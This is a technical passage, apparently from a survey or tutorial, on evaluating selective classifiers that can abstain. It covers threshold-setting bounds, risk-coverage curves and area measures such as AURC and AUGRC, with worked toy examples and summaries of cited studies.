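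The models differ in where they put the threshold. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, of which 500 have a 2% chance of error, 300 have a 10% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. At a price of 0.2, it should answer the first two groups. It then has 80% coverage and an expected 40 errors, a selective risk of 5%. A permitted risk of 5% or a required coverage of 80% would lead to the same 800 answers.

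A permitted risk of 10% leads to a different rule from a price of 0.1 for abstaining. With 40 expected errors in the first 800 answers, the classifier can also answer two thirds of the last group before its average risk reaches 10%. It answers these inputs despite their 40% chance of error because the average includes the first 800, where the expected error rate is only 5%. At a price of 0.1, Chow's rule would leave the whole last group to the doctor.

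Shekhar and colleagues note that the best rule under a cap on abstentions is the same as with a fixed price, except that the engineer must estimate the threshold from data. They credit Chow's 1957 paper with first deriving the best rule under such a cap. Part of the estimation needs no labels, because coverage does not depend on which answers are right and can be measured on unlabelled inputs.

In the theory of Franc and colleagues, a classifier can reach the optimum if it makes the best possible predictions and its confidence score ranks inputs by their true chance of error. Real classifiers generally meet neither condition, and the theorem gives no way to compare two imperfect classifiers.

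For example, let H have a 1% chance of error on 500 inputs and a 30% chance on the other 500, with a confidence score that separates the two groups. Let K have a 12% chance of error on all 1,000, so its confidence score is of no use. An engineer can set both thresholds freely, and still each of the three models can favour either classifier:

| Requirement | H | K | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 0.20 | Cost 105 | Cost 120 | H |
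| Price 0.25 | Cost 130 | Cost 120 | K |
| Risk at most 5% | Coverage 58% | Coverage 0% | H |
| Risk at most 12% | Coverage 81% | Coverage 100% | K |
| Coverage at least 50% | Risk 1% | Risk 12% | H |
| Coverage 100% | Risk 15.5% | Risk 12% | K |

The order also changed in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, which compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. At each required coverage, an ensemble of neural networks that averaged their softmax outputs had the best average rank for selective error, but the group of top methods without statistically significant differences contained between 8 and 14 of the 18. When the researchers instead fixed a permitted error rate and compared coverage, SCROSS, which sets its softmax threshold by cross-validation, came first. At the strictest error target, it answered 55.8% of inputs on average, compared with 48.1% for the ensemble.

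### Thresholds often miss their target

A ranking by targets assumes that the classifiers meet them. An engineer sets the threshold on one sample, and coverage and risk will be somewhat different on other inputs. Pietraszek measured these differences on 15 datasets. The share of declined inputs differed from its target by 8% of the target on average, with a standard deviation of 19%. Where the target was a reduction in the cost of errors, the average difference was 31% and the standard deviation 118%. Coverage is easier to control because every input in the sample helps to estimate it, whereas an estimate of risk depends on a small number of errors.

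Pugnana and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 10% for setting the threshold, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They set seven coverage targets from 70% to 99% and measured the coverage on 100 random resamples of the test set.

On the two-class datasets, the methods reached their coverage target between 39.9% and 56.5% of the time. Frequent misses are expected, because a threshold aimed exactly at the target should fall short about half the time. Most misses were small. The best method fell no more than one percentage point short 88.7% of the time, and two methods never fell more than five points short. These figures probably understate the variation, because the researchers resampled only the test set and kept a single sample for setting each threshold.

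For risk targets, Pugnana and colleagues used SGR, an algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017. SGR calculates an upper bound on the true selective risk at various thresholds, and looks for the threshold that gives the most coverage while keeping the bound within the target. Pugnana and colleagues set it so that the bound would fail with a probability of at most 0.001. The strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. At that target, the average ratio of observed risk to permitted risk ranged from 0.32 for the best method to 2.97 for the worst.

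Such large overruns seem to contradict the guarantee. A likely reason is that SGR's guarantee applies to the bound it returns, which may be above the target when the sample is too small or the classifier too weak. The algorithm did better in *When should we trust the annotation?*, which set thresholds on half of 17,556 mass spectra and tested them on the other half. The observed risk stayed below the target at every point tested. Coverage depended heavily on the task. The system could answer up to 87% of spectra at a permitted risk of 50% when the correct molecule only had to be among the top 20 candidates, but only a small share when it had to be the first candidate.

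Many engineers skip the bound and take the loosest threshold at which the risk in their own sample is within the target. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this practice on simulated data, using 200 examples to set the threshold. With a 5% target, the risk on new data exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The failure rate can exceed one half because the search favours thresholds that had few errors by luck. On real recordings of machine sounds and sets of genuine and AI-generated images, the practice failed in 20% to 68% of random splits, while rules that used a bound failed in at most 2%.

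A bound costs coverage, and the cost depends on which bound the engineer uses. In one simulation by Zhou and Wang, 10% of predictions were wrong and the permitted risk was also 10%. These are the results of three ways of setting the threshold:

| Rule for setting the threshold | Average coverage | Trials over the permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Observed risk only | 98.2% | 9% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound | 54.5% | 0% |
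| Hoeffding bound | 0% | 0% |

The classifier was the same in every row. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of the number of errors, while the Hoeffding bound is a looser general formula. With 200 examples and a 5% target, the Clopper-Pearson bound requires at least 149 accepted examples with no errors, and the Hoeffding bound would require 1,520, more than the sample contains. Coverage at a permitted risk is therefore a fair way to compare two classifiers only if the evaluator uses the same bound, confidence level and sample size for both.

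In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) followed that practice to compare five confidence scores for one image classifier, which was right on 92.92% of test images. With 1,000 images for setting the threshold and a 5% risk target, a score based on the entropy of the softmax output (how evenly it spreads over the classes) accepted 84.82% of test images. A score that also used the network's internal features accepted 80.61%. The observed risks were 2.05% and 2.21%, less than half the target, because the bound includes a margin for an unlucky sample. With only 250 images, no threshold met the target for the second score, so its coverage fell to zero. The experiment used one dataset and one training run, so the four-point gap in coverage with 1,000 images may not hold elsewhere.

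Bounds of this kind also assume that new inputs resemble the sample. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs with different error rates, set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three. With a Clopper-Pearson bound, the risk exceeded the 10% target in 27% of trials, although the bound allowed for this in only 10%. When they mixed all six groups into both samples, the risk never exceeded the target. They then calculated a threshold for each group and used the strictest one, which reduced failures to 1% of trials but lowered average coverage from 62% to 2%.

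## What does the whole score-coverage curve show, and what if two curves cross?

A penalty or a target compares classifiers at one operating point each. An evaluator who can change the thresholds can compare them at every coverage. A answered 600 of 1,000 inputs with 95% accuracy, and B answered 800 with 90%. Raising B's threshold until B also answers 600 would show which is more accurate at that coverage. Plotting a classifier's selective score against its coverage at every threshold gives its score-coverage curve. When the score is selective risk, this is called the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better.

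### Building a curve from ten predictions

Suppose two systems, M and N, classify the same ten inputs, and an evaluator ranks each system's predictions from most to least confident. M is wrong at ranks 1 and 10, its most and least confident predictions. N is wrong at ranks 5 and 6. If they answer everything, both are right on eight of the ten.

The evaluator starts with a threshold so high that only the top prediction passes. Coverage is then 10%, and the selective risk is 100% for M and 0% for N. Lowering the threshold to let the next prediction through brings M to one error in two answers, or 50%, while N still has none. Eight more steps complete both curves:

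| Coverage | M's errors so far | M's selective risk | N's errors so far | N's selective risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% | N |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% | N |
| 30% | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0% | N |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% | N |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% | Tie |
| 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 2 | 33.3% | M |
| 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 2 | 28.6% | M |
| 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 2 | 25% | M |
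| 90% | 1 | 11.1% | 2 | 22.2% | M |
| 100% | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% | Tie |

The curves cross at 50% coverage, so the better system depends on the coverage needed. A clinic whose doctor can read six of every ten photographs should use N, which makes no errors on the other four. If the doctor can read only one in ten, M is better because it makes one error in nine answers, while N makes two.

We can also use the same table to compare coverage at a permitted risk. At 15%, M can answer 90% of inputs and N only 40%. At 10%, N can still answer 40%, but M can't answer any because its risk is never that low.

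*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) builds its curves this way, using the network's highest class probability as the confidence score. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as separate numbers. For M and N, a reader who saw only those two numbers would find M well ahead and would not learn that N is better at low coverage.

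A system that declines inputs at random has a flat curve at its overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* points out. That rate is 20% for both M and N. M's curve is above 20% up to 40% coverage, and N's is above it from 60% to 90%, so each does worse than random selection over those ranges.

With n test predictions, coverage moves in steps of 1/n, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes, if no two predictions have the same confidence score. A threshold cannot separate tied predictions, so the curve skips the points between them. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), suggests breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. The left end of a curve also needs caution because it depends on very few answers. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns that the curve may be incomplete as coverage approaches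 zero.

### Curves that cross and curves that do not

A system whose curve is below another's at every coverage above zero is better for every target and every penalty for abstaining. Whatever threshold suits the worse system, an engineer can set the better one to the same coverage, where it makes fewer errors. Curves can therefore rank some classifiers that single operating points leave unranked. If the curves cross, the user still has to specify the required coverage, the required risk or the penalty for abstaining.

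*Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) is an early study of how often this happens. It tested the common assumption that the best classifier without a reject option would also be the best with one. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the answered inputs against the share of inputs declined. It contains the same information as a risk-coverage curve, with both axes reversed.

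Nadeem and colleagues described three relations between a pair of curves:

- **Crossing:** one classifier is more accurate at some rejection rates and less accurate at others.
- **Diverging:** the classifiers are almost equally accurate when they answer everything, and one pulls ahead as both decline more.
- **Evenly spaced:** one classifier leads by a similar margin throughout.

These descriptions have no numerical cut-offs, so some pairs could fit more than one.

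Nadeem and colleagues studied classifiers for microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, usually for fewer than a hundred patients. Accuracy estimates from so few patients are poor, so the team began with artificial data. They generated two classes of examples with 20 informative and 380 irrelevant features, and trained five kinds of classifier on 50, 100 or 200 examples. They tested the classifiers on 10,000 new examples at 500 rejection levels and averaged the curves over 100 repetitions. Other artificial datasets took their parameters from real cancer data.

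In one experiment with 50 training examples, a radial support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, was about 87% accurate when it answered everything. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was about 85% accurate. But when both declined half of the examples, the random forest was more accurate. A linear support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis were almost equally accurate when they answered everything. The linear support vector machine was more accurate when both declined between about 3% and 45% of the examples, and less accurate when they declined more.

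Ninety experiments with artificial data produced 43 cases of crossing curves, 64 of diverging curves and 22 of evenly spaced ones. The total exceeds 90 because each experiment compared several classifiers. The curves of five pairs of methods also crossed on real colon cancer data from 62 people, although some of those crossings may be accidental because the sample is so small.

Nadeem and colleagues recommend choosing a classifier by fixing either the accuracy or the rejection rate, much as in Pietraszek's two target models. When curves cross, they also recommend the classifier that outperforms the others. That advice is incomplete because the better classifier changes at the crossing.

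### What gives a curve its shape

A curve's height at full coverage depends only on how many errors the classifier makes, but at lower coverage it also depends on where those errors fall in the confidence order. The random forest made more errors than the support vector machine, but more of them must have been among its less confident predictions.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare each curve with the best one possible for a classifier of the same accuracy. If a is the accuracy at full coverage and c is the coverage, then

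highest possible selective accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

A classifier reaches this perfect-ordering bound if it assigns higher confidence to every correct prediction than to any wrong one. Suppose it is correct on 850 of 1,000 inputs. It can then answer up to 850 without an error. To answer 900, it must include at least 50 wrong predictions, so its accuracy on those 900 is at most 850/900, or 94.4%.

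For M and N, the bound is 100% up to 80% coverage, 88.9% at 90% coverage, and 80% at full coverage. N reaches the bound up to 40% coverage, and M reaches it at 90% coverage. At 80% coverage, M is 12.5 percentage points below the bound and N is 25 points below.

Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall the selective classification gap and trace it to five sources:

| Source | What it means | Suggested remedy |
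|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input does not determine the right label | Collect several labels per example |
| Approximation error | The classifier errs more on answered inputs than the best possible classifier would | Use a larger model or learn from a stronger one |
| Ranking error | The answered inputs are not those most likely to be classified correctly | Use an ensemble or a score trained to predict correctness |
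| Statistical noise | The test sample is finite | Use more evaluation data |
| Other slack | Training is incomplete, or new inputs differ from the training data | Improve the training or adapt the model to the new data |

Ranking error at coverage c is the classifier's expected accuracy on the fraction c of inputs it is most likely to get right, minus its expected accuracy on the inputs it actually answers at that coverage.

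The theorem bounds the gap by the sum of the five terms but does not divide the gap among them. Bayes noise and approximation error, as described in the table, already add up to the expected selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The sources also interact, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge, since a larger model often improves both the predictions and their order.

Bayes noise can make the bound unattainable. The classifier K in the previous section had a 12% chance of error on every input, so its risk-coverage curve is flat at 12%. If those errors come from labels that the inputs don't determine, no confidence score computed from the inputs can improve on this. The bound for an 88% accurate classifier is still zero error at 88% coverage.

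### Experiments on the gap

Rabanser and Papernot first used artificial data with two crescent-shaped classes. Adding noise made the crescents overlap more and lowered the accuracy-coverage curve. Replacing a simple linear model with a small neural network narrowed the gap.

They then tested several methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the results for a small network, with the gap averaged over all coverages. Calibration error measures how far the stated confidence is from the share of predictions that are right.

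| Method | Average gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 8.6 points | 0.142 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5 points | 0.008 |
| Self-adaptive training | 8.1 points | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 6.5 points | 0.019 |

Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before the softmax, almost eliminated the calibration error but barely changed the gap. Any adjustment that keeps the order of the confidence scores leaves the curve unchanged. Temperature scaling always keeps that order when there are two classes, but it can change the order when there are three or more. In an example by Rabanser and Papernot, dividing the raw scores by 3 lowers one input's confidence from 57.6% to 41.1% and another's from 51.2% to 42.8%, which reverses their order.

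Self-adaptive training, which revises uncertain labels during training, and the ensemble can change the predictions as well as their order, so a better curve doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier is better at deciding when to abstain. *Towards Better Selective Classification* argues that several methods that build abstention into training owe their good results to a better underlying classifier, not to their selection mechanisms. Using a larger network also had a greater effect than any of the methods in the table. With the highest softmax value as the score, the average gap was 3.3 points for ResNet-18 and 3.1 for WideResNet-50.

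A smaller experiment used two versions of the language model Gemma 3, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice tests. The larger model had the smaller gap on both. But a more accurate classifier has a smaller gap even if it declines inputs at random. Averaging the bound over all coverages and subtracting a gives a random-order gap of a × ln(1/a), which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

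| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap with random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 11.4 points | 32.4 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 9.1 points | 25.7 points |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 10.7 points | 30.8 points |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 8.2 points | 21.9 points |

In every row, the model's gap is between 35% and 37% of the random-order gap. The larger model's higher accuracy is therefore enough to explain its smaller gap, and there is no sign in the figures that it ordered its answers better.

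The researchers also split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the 4-billion version, the average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter and 31.6 points on the noisiest. A random order gives a gap of at most 36.8 points, whatever the model's accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the confidence score was little better than chance, if at all. The small gap on the easiest quarter is less informative, because even a random order would give a 95% accurate model a gap of only 4.9 points.

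The accuracy-coverage curve also fell further below its bound when the inputs changed. The gap widened as blur, noise and other distortions in photographs became more severe, and when a cancer-detection network received tissue images from a hospital not in its training data. A curve measured before deployment can therefore overstate how well abstention will filter out errors.

### When a curve is hard to draw

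An evaluator must be able to vary a classifier's abstention threshold to draw its curve. If two black-box services each provide only one operating point, the evaluator cannot tell whether their curves would cross.

The curve is also hard to plot for a rule trained for a particular coverage, such as SelectiveNet's, because a fair test at ten coverages requires ten training runs. The ten points then come from ten different networks, and the network trained for 80% coverage may abstain on an input that the 70% network answers. Moving the threshold of a single trained network takes less compute, but its training focused on the inputs it would answer at its original target coverage.

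Hanczar showed that the common practice of joining a few available points with straight lines overestimates performance. Suppose a classifier has a selective risk of 1% at 20% coverage and 9% at 80% coverage. A straight line gives a risk of 5% at 50% coverage. An engineer could obtain 50% coverage by choosing one of the two thresholds at random, with equal probability, for each input. On 1,000 inputs, this would give on average 100 answers with 1 error from the strict threshold and 400 answers with 36 errors from the lenient one. The risk is 37/500, or 7.4%, because most of the answers come from the lenient threshold.

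### Precision and recall instead of accuracy

Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If 95% of eyes are healthy, a program that calls every eye healthy is 95% accurate. In *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, Fischer and Wollstadt (2023) therefore proposed plotting precision and recall against the share of inputs answered. Among the answered inputs, precision is the share of positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.

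For example, suppose that a program screens 1,000 eyes, 50 of them diseased:

| | All 1,000 answered | 600 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes found | 40 | 5 |
| Diseased eyes missed | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 20 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 98.7% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

Fischer and Wollstadt examined data on 147 adrenal tumours (102 benign and 45 malignant). As the threshold rose and the classifier abstained more often, its accuracy on the answered cases increased, but its precision and recall fell. When it answered at least 80% of cases, the accuracy and precision curves were still similar, but the recall curve had a different shape.

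They conclude that accuracy curves are unsuitable for imbalanced data. But recall on answered inputs can mislead in the other direction. In the example, it falls from 80% to 50% even though the program misses 5 diseased eyes instead of 10, because this measure leaves out the 40 diseased eyes sent to the doctor. A clinic should therefore also count missed cases as a share of all diseased eyes, which here falls from 20% to 10%.

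### Plotting cost against price

Hanczar compared three plots for classifiers that can abstain: the ROC plot, which shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate; the error-reject plot; and his own plot of total loss against the penalty for abstaining. He found the ROC plot the least convenient for these classifiers, but recommended it for problems where one class matters more than the other.

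On the cost plot, a classifier with a movable threshold has one line for each setting, and its cost at a given price is the lowest of them. These are the cheapest settings for M and N on the ten inputs, if refusing everything is allowed:

| Price ρ | M's best setting | M's cost | N's best setting | N's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Refuse everything | 1.0 | Answer 4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | Answer 9 | 1.2 | Answer 4 | 1.2 |
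| 0.3 | Answer 9 | 1.3 | Answer 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | Answer 9 | 1.5 | Answer everything | 2.0 |

N has the lower loss when the penalty for abstaining is below 0.2, and M does when it is between 0.2 and 1. The plot of loss against penalty is easier to use for someone who knows roughly how large the penalty is but has no target coverage. It also leaves out settings that never give the lowest loss. For example, the risk-coverage curve prominently shows M's 100% risk at 10% coverage, but at any penalty above zero M has a lower loss if it answers nine inputs than if it answers one.

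## What does the area under the curve measure, and when does it mislead?

The risk-coverage curves of M and N cross at 50% coverage, so neither system is better for every user. Researchers who want a ranking usually average the selective risk along each curve. This average is called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced it in 2018. Traub and colleagues describe it as the most prevalent measure that covers all thresholds at once, and in 2026 *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* still called it a popular summary.

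Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone draws the required coverage at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and sets the threshold to match. On a test set of n predictions, AURC is the plain average of the selective risks at coverages 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The ten risks average 0.303 for M and 0.149 for N.

N has a much better AURC than M, although both systems are right on eight of the ten inputs. About half of M's total comes from its risks at 10% and 20% coverage, which are high because of a single wrong prediction.

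If one curve lies below another at every coverage, it has the smaller area however the coverages are weighted. The area is therefore needed only to rank systems whose curves cross, and for those systems the ranking can depend on the weighting.

### How much one error counts

An error at rank k in the confidence order does no harm until the system answers k inputs. From then on it is one of the answers, and when the system answers t inputs it adds 1/t to the selective risk. Averaged over all n coverages, its contribution to AURC is

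(1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n).

With ten predictions, an error adds 0.293 to the area at rank 1, 0.085 at rank 5, 0.065 at rank 6 and 0.010 at rank 10. M's errors at ranks 1 and 10 therefore add 0.303, while N's errors at ranks 5 and 6 add 0.149.

The larger the test set, the more an error on the most confident prediction counts relative to one in the middle of the order. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a whole population of inputs. An error on an input has weight −ln u, where u is the share of inputs with higher confidence scores, and this weight grows without limit as u approaches zero. On a test set of 10,000, an error on the most confident prediction counts as much as 14 errors in the middle of the order.

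Zhou and colleagues consider this weight extreme because the order of the most confident predictions usually means little. For example, a network might give one image a score of 0.9998 and another 0.9997. For training networks, they propose a similar loss with a constant weight for all predictions above a chosen confidence.

Other researchers want the steep weights. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a variant of AURC as its main measure to emphasize errors made with high confidence. These errors remain among the answers as the confidence threshold rises. If a program is highly confident that a piece of malware is harmless, even a strict threshold will let the mistake through.

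The malware study also points out that failure AUROC can hide such errors. M and N, for example, each have 8 right and 2 wrong predictions, which makes 16 pairs of one right and one wrong. In each system, the right prediction has the higher score in 8 of these pairs, so failure AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a random order. But N's four most confident predictions are all right, while M's most confident prediction is wrong.

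The weight also depends only on rank, so AURC does not account for how much harm each error does. Lei and colleagues prove this limitation.

### Subtracting the effect of accuracy

AURC depends on how many errors a classifier makes as well as on where they fall in the confidence order. For a classifier with accuracy a, the two reference values are

- AURC with a perfect order = 1 − a + a × ln a
- AURC with a random order = 1 − a

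A classifier that is often wrong has a high area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) even if its confidence score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With such a ranking, the AURC is 0.005 at 90% accuracy and 0.153 at 50% accuracy.

Geifman and his co-authors proposed excess AURC for comparing confidence scores across classifiers. It is the AURC minus the value it would have under a perfect order, which ranks every error below every correct answer. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes the aim as a unitless measure that applies across models. Rabanser and Papernot note that excess AURC equals their selective classification gap averaged over all coverages. For M and N, a perfect order would put the two errors at ranks 9 and 10, giving an AURC of 0.031. The excess is therefore 0.272 for M and 0.118 for N.

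As the Gemma 3 results showed, subtraction does not remove the effect of accuracy. With a random order, the excess is 0.306 at 60% accuracy and 0.049 at 95%. Both confidence scores are useless, but the second looks six times better. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore divides the excess by its value for a random order:

normalized AURC = (AURC − AURC with a perfect order) / (error rate − AURC with a perfect order).

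The normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy. Both versions of Gemma 3 had a value between 0.35 and 0.37.

Between the two extremes, some effect of accuracy remains. Suppose a confidence score is high for three quarters of the right predictions and a quarter of the wrong ones, and otherwise random. Its failure AUROC is 0.75 for any classifier, but its areas are not constant:

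| Accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.327 | 0.173 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.44 |

Normalizing reduces a fourfold difference to a small one. It can't change the ranking of two confidence scores for the same classifier, because it subtracts the same number from both AURCs and divides both results by the same number. M and N have the same accuracy, so N stays ahead, with a normalized AURC of 0.70 against M's 1.61. By this measure M's order is worse than random and N's is better, although both have a failure AUROC at chance level. Traub and colleagues object to normalized AURC because it keeps AURC's weights.

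### The case for generalized risk

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC averages the wrong quantity, selective risk. Selective risk describes only the inputs that the system answers, but someone assessing a system at all thresholds does not yet know which inputs those will be. They instead use the area under the generalized-risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages generalized risk, the number of wrong answers as a share of all inputs, over all coverages.

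They list five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds, and AUGRC meets all five:

| Requirement | Meaning | Measures that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | It responds to both accuracy and the quality of the confidence order | Failure AUROC |
| Monotonicity | It improves when one of these improves and the other stays the same | AURC, excess AURC, failure AUROC, Brier score |
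| Interpretable ranking | It judges the order by how far it is from a perfect one, as AUROC does | AURC, excess AURC |
| Any confidence score | It works with scores that do not come from the classifier's own output | Brier score |
| Any error measure | It works with losses other than right or wrong | Failure AUROC, Brier score |

Traub and colleagues also have reservations about how well AURC meets the last requirement, because losses of many different sizes could make its uneven weights a bigger problem. Some less common measures do worse. One, based on the F1 score, is supposed to be higher for better classifiers, but it gives 0.61 to a classifier that is always right and 0.71 to one that is right 56% of the time, if the second is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

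To see how the two areas differ, suppose ten clinics each photograph ten patients. One clinic lets the program answer for one patient, another for two, and so on up to ten. With either M or N, the clinics give 55 answers in total, and 11 are wrong. AUGRC is the number of wrong answers divided by all 100 patients, which is 0.11 for both systems. AURC is the average of the ten clinics' error rates, so a clinic that answers for one patient counts as much as one that answers for all ten.

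In AUGRC, an error at rank k contributes (n − k + 1)/n², which falls in equal steps from the top of the order to the bottom. With ten predictions, the most confident error counts 10 times as much as the least confident, compared with 29 times in AURC. A third system, P, shows what this can do to a ranking:

| System | Ranks of errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
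| M | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| N | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| P | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

P is less accurate than M and has a lower failure AUROC, but its AURC is better. M has the better AUGRC. Traub and colleagues give a similar example with 20 predictions to show that AURC is not monotonic.

### Why AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC

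For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, Traub and colleagues prove that

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy when the system answers everything.

There is a short way to see why. To draw a coverage at random, an evaluator can pick an input at random and set the threshold at its confidence score. AUGRC is then the chance that another random input is wrong and has a higher score than the first. There are two ways this can happen:

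- **Both inputs are wrong.** This has probability (1 − acc)², and the second input has the higher score half of the time.
- **The first is right and the second is wrong.** This has probability acc × (1 − acc), and the wrong one has the higher score with probability 1 − failure AUROC.

Adding the two cases gives the formula. A perfect order leaves only the formula's last term, and a random order gives an AUGRC of half the error rate. AUGRC can't exceed 0.5.

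For M and N, the formula gives 0.10, while direct summation gives 0.11. The sum uses the risk at the end of each coverage step, which adds the error rate divided by 2n, here 0.01. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), which uses AUGRC to choose between models, avoids this by joining the points with straight lines. It warns that the difference can change a comparison.

The quantity now called AUGRC predates that name. Chow's error-reject curve already plotted generalized risk, and in 2021 Franc and colleagues proposed a training loss that direct summation shows is equal to AUGRC. They offered it as an approximation to AURC that is easier to minimize because it does not require sorting the predictions. The approximation can be rough, since M and N have the same value of this loss but their AURCs differ by a factor of two.

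### How often the two areas disagree in practice

Traub and colleagues used results from an existing benchmark to rank 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC on six image datasets. The images included house numbers, everyday objects, wild animals and tissue samples. To check that the rankings did not depend on a few test images, they resampled each test set 500 times and ranked the scores by their average position. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. Each measure's ranking was mostly stable across the resamples, so chance variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the differences.

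The size of the effect depends on how the ranks are computed. The paper also lists ranks for the original test sets without resampling, where tied scores share a rank. In that list, the top three differ on three of the six datasets.

Some of the changes in rank also come from how the networks were trained. Several of the methods have settings that an engineer must choose, and Traub and colleagues used each measure to select the settings for its own ranking. On the BREEDS dataset, one score ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When both measures were applied to networks with the same settings, that score ranked joint first by AURC and second by AUGRC, so the choice of measure had affected its rank mostly by leading to a different network.

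A change on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, did not depend on the settings. It involved two methods:

- **DeepGamblers** trains a network with an extra "no answer" output and uses that output to measure confidence.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs a network several times with random parts switched off, and measures confidence by the entropy of the averaged output.

DeepGamblers was more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout and ordered its predictions better by confidence, but it had a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors, all made with very high confidence, produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, at coverages up to about 27%. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of both methods and found that the images were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

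If an image is mislabelled, the network's confidence in a different answer may be justified, but AURC still penalizes it heavily for the labeller's mistake. On 10,000 images, an error on the most confident prediction counts the same as 9.8 average errors in AURC and 2 in AUGRC, so AUGRC reduces the effect of bad labels but doesn't remove it. Someone who wants to use AURC because confident errors are dangerous can first check the highest-ranked errors and correct any wrong labels. There are usually few enough to check by hand.

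The experiment shows that the two measures often disagree, but it can't show which one a user should follow, because that depends on the coverages the user cares about.

### AUGRC also favours some coverages

Generalized risk is coverage times selective risk. With R(c) for the selective risk at coverage c, the two areas are

AURC = ∫ R(c) dc and AUGRC = ∫ c × R(c) dc.

AURC and AUGRC are both weighted sums of the same selective risks. AURC weights every coverage equally, while AUGRC weights each coverage in proportion to its size. Coverages below 10% therefore get 10% of the total weight in AURC and 1% in AUGRC, while coverages above 70% get 30% in AURC and 51% in AUGRC.

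The weights in AUGRC are well justified when coverage is random, with all values equally likely. At coverage c, the loss per input is the generalized risk plus ρ(1 − c), where ρ is the penalty for abstaining. Averaged over all coverages, this is AUGRC + ρ/2. Since ρ/2 is the same for every system, the system with the lower AUGRC has the lower expected loss whatever the value of ρ.

But few users have a random coverage. A clinic sets its threshold according to its doctor's time or the harm that an error does. Suppose instead that the abstention price varies between clinics, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and each clinic chooses the cheapest setting for its own price. M then has the lower average cost. These are four ways to average over the same two systems:

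| What is averaged | M | N | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk over all coverages (AURC) | 0.303 | 0.149 | N |
| Generalized risk over all coverages (AUGRC) | 0.11 | 0.11 | Tie |
| Selective risk over coverages from 70% to 100% | 0.145 | 0.239 | M |
| Lowest cost per input over all prices | 0.144 | 0.167 | M |

The five requirements do not determine which average to use. The third requires a measure that treats the confidence order as AUROC does, and Traub and colleagues also judge monotonicity by failure AUROC. AURC and AUGRC are both monotonic in a more basic sense. Both always fall when a wrong prediction is moved below a right one in the confidence order, or is corrected without changing the order. They can rank two systems differently only when one system's order is better than the other's in some places and worse in others.

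M and P are such a pair. AUGRC ranks M first, consistent with M's higher accuracy and failure AUROC. But a clinic that wants the program to answer only the three highest-confidence cases in ten should choose P, which makes no errors on those cases, whereas M makes one. For that clinic, AURC gives the right ranking, and the supposed failure of monotonicity is harmless.

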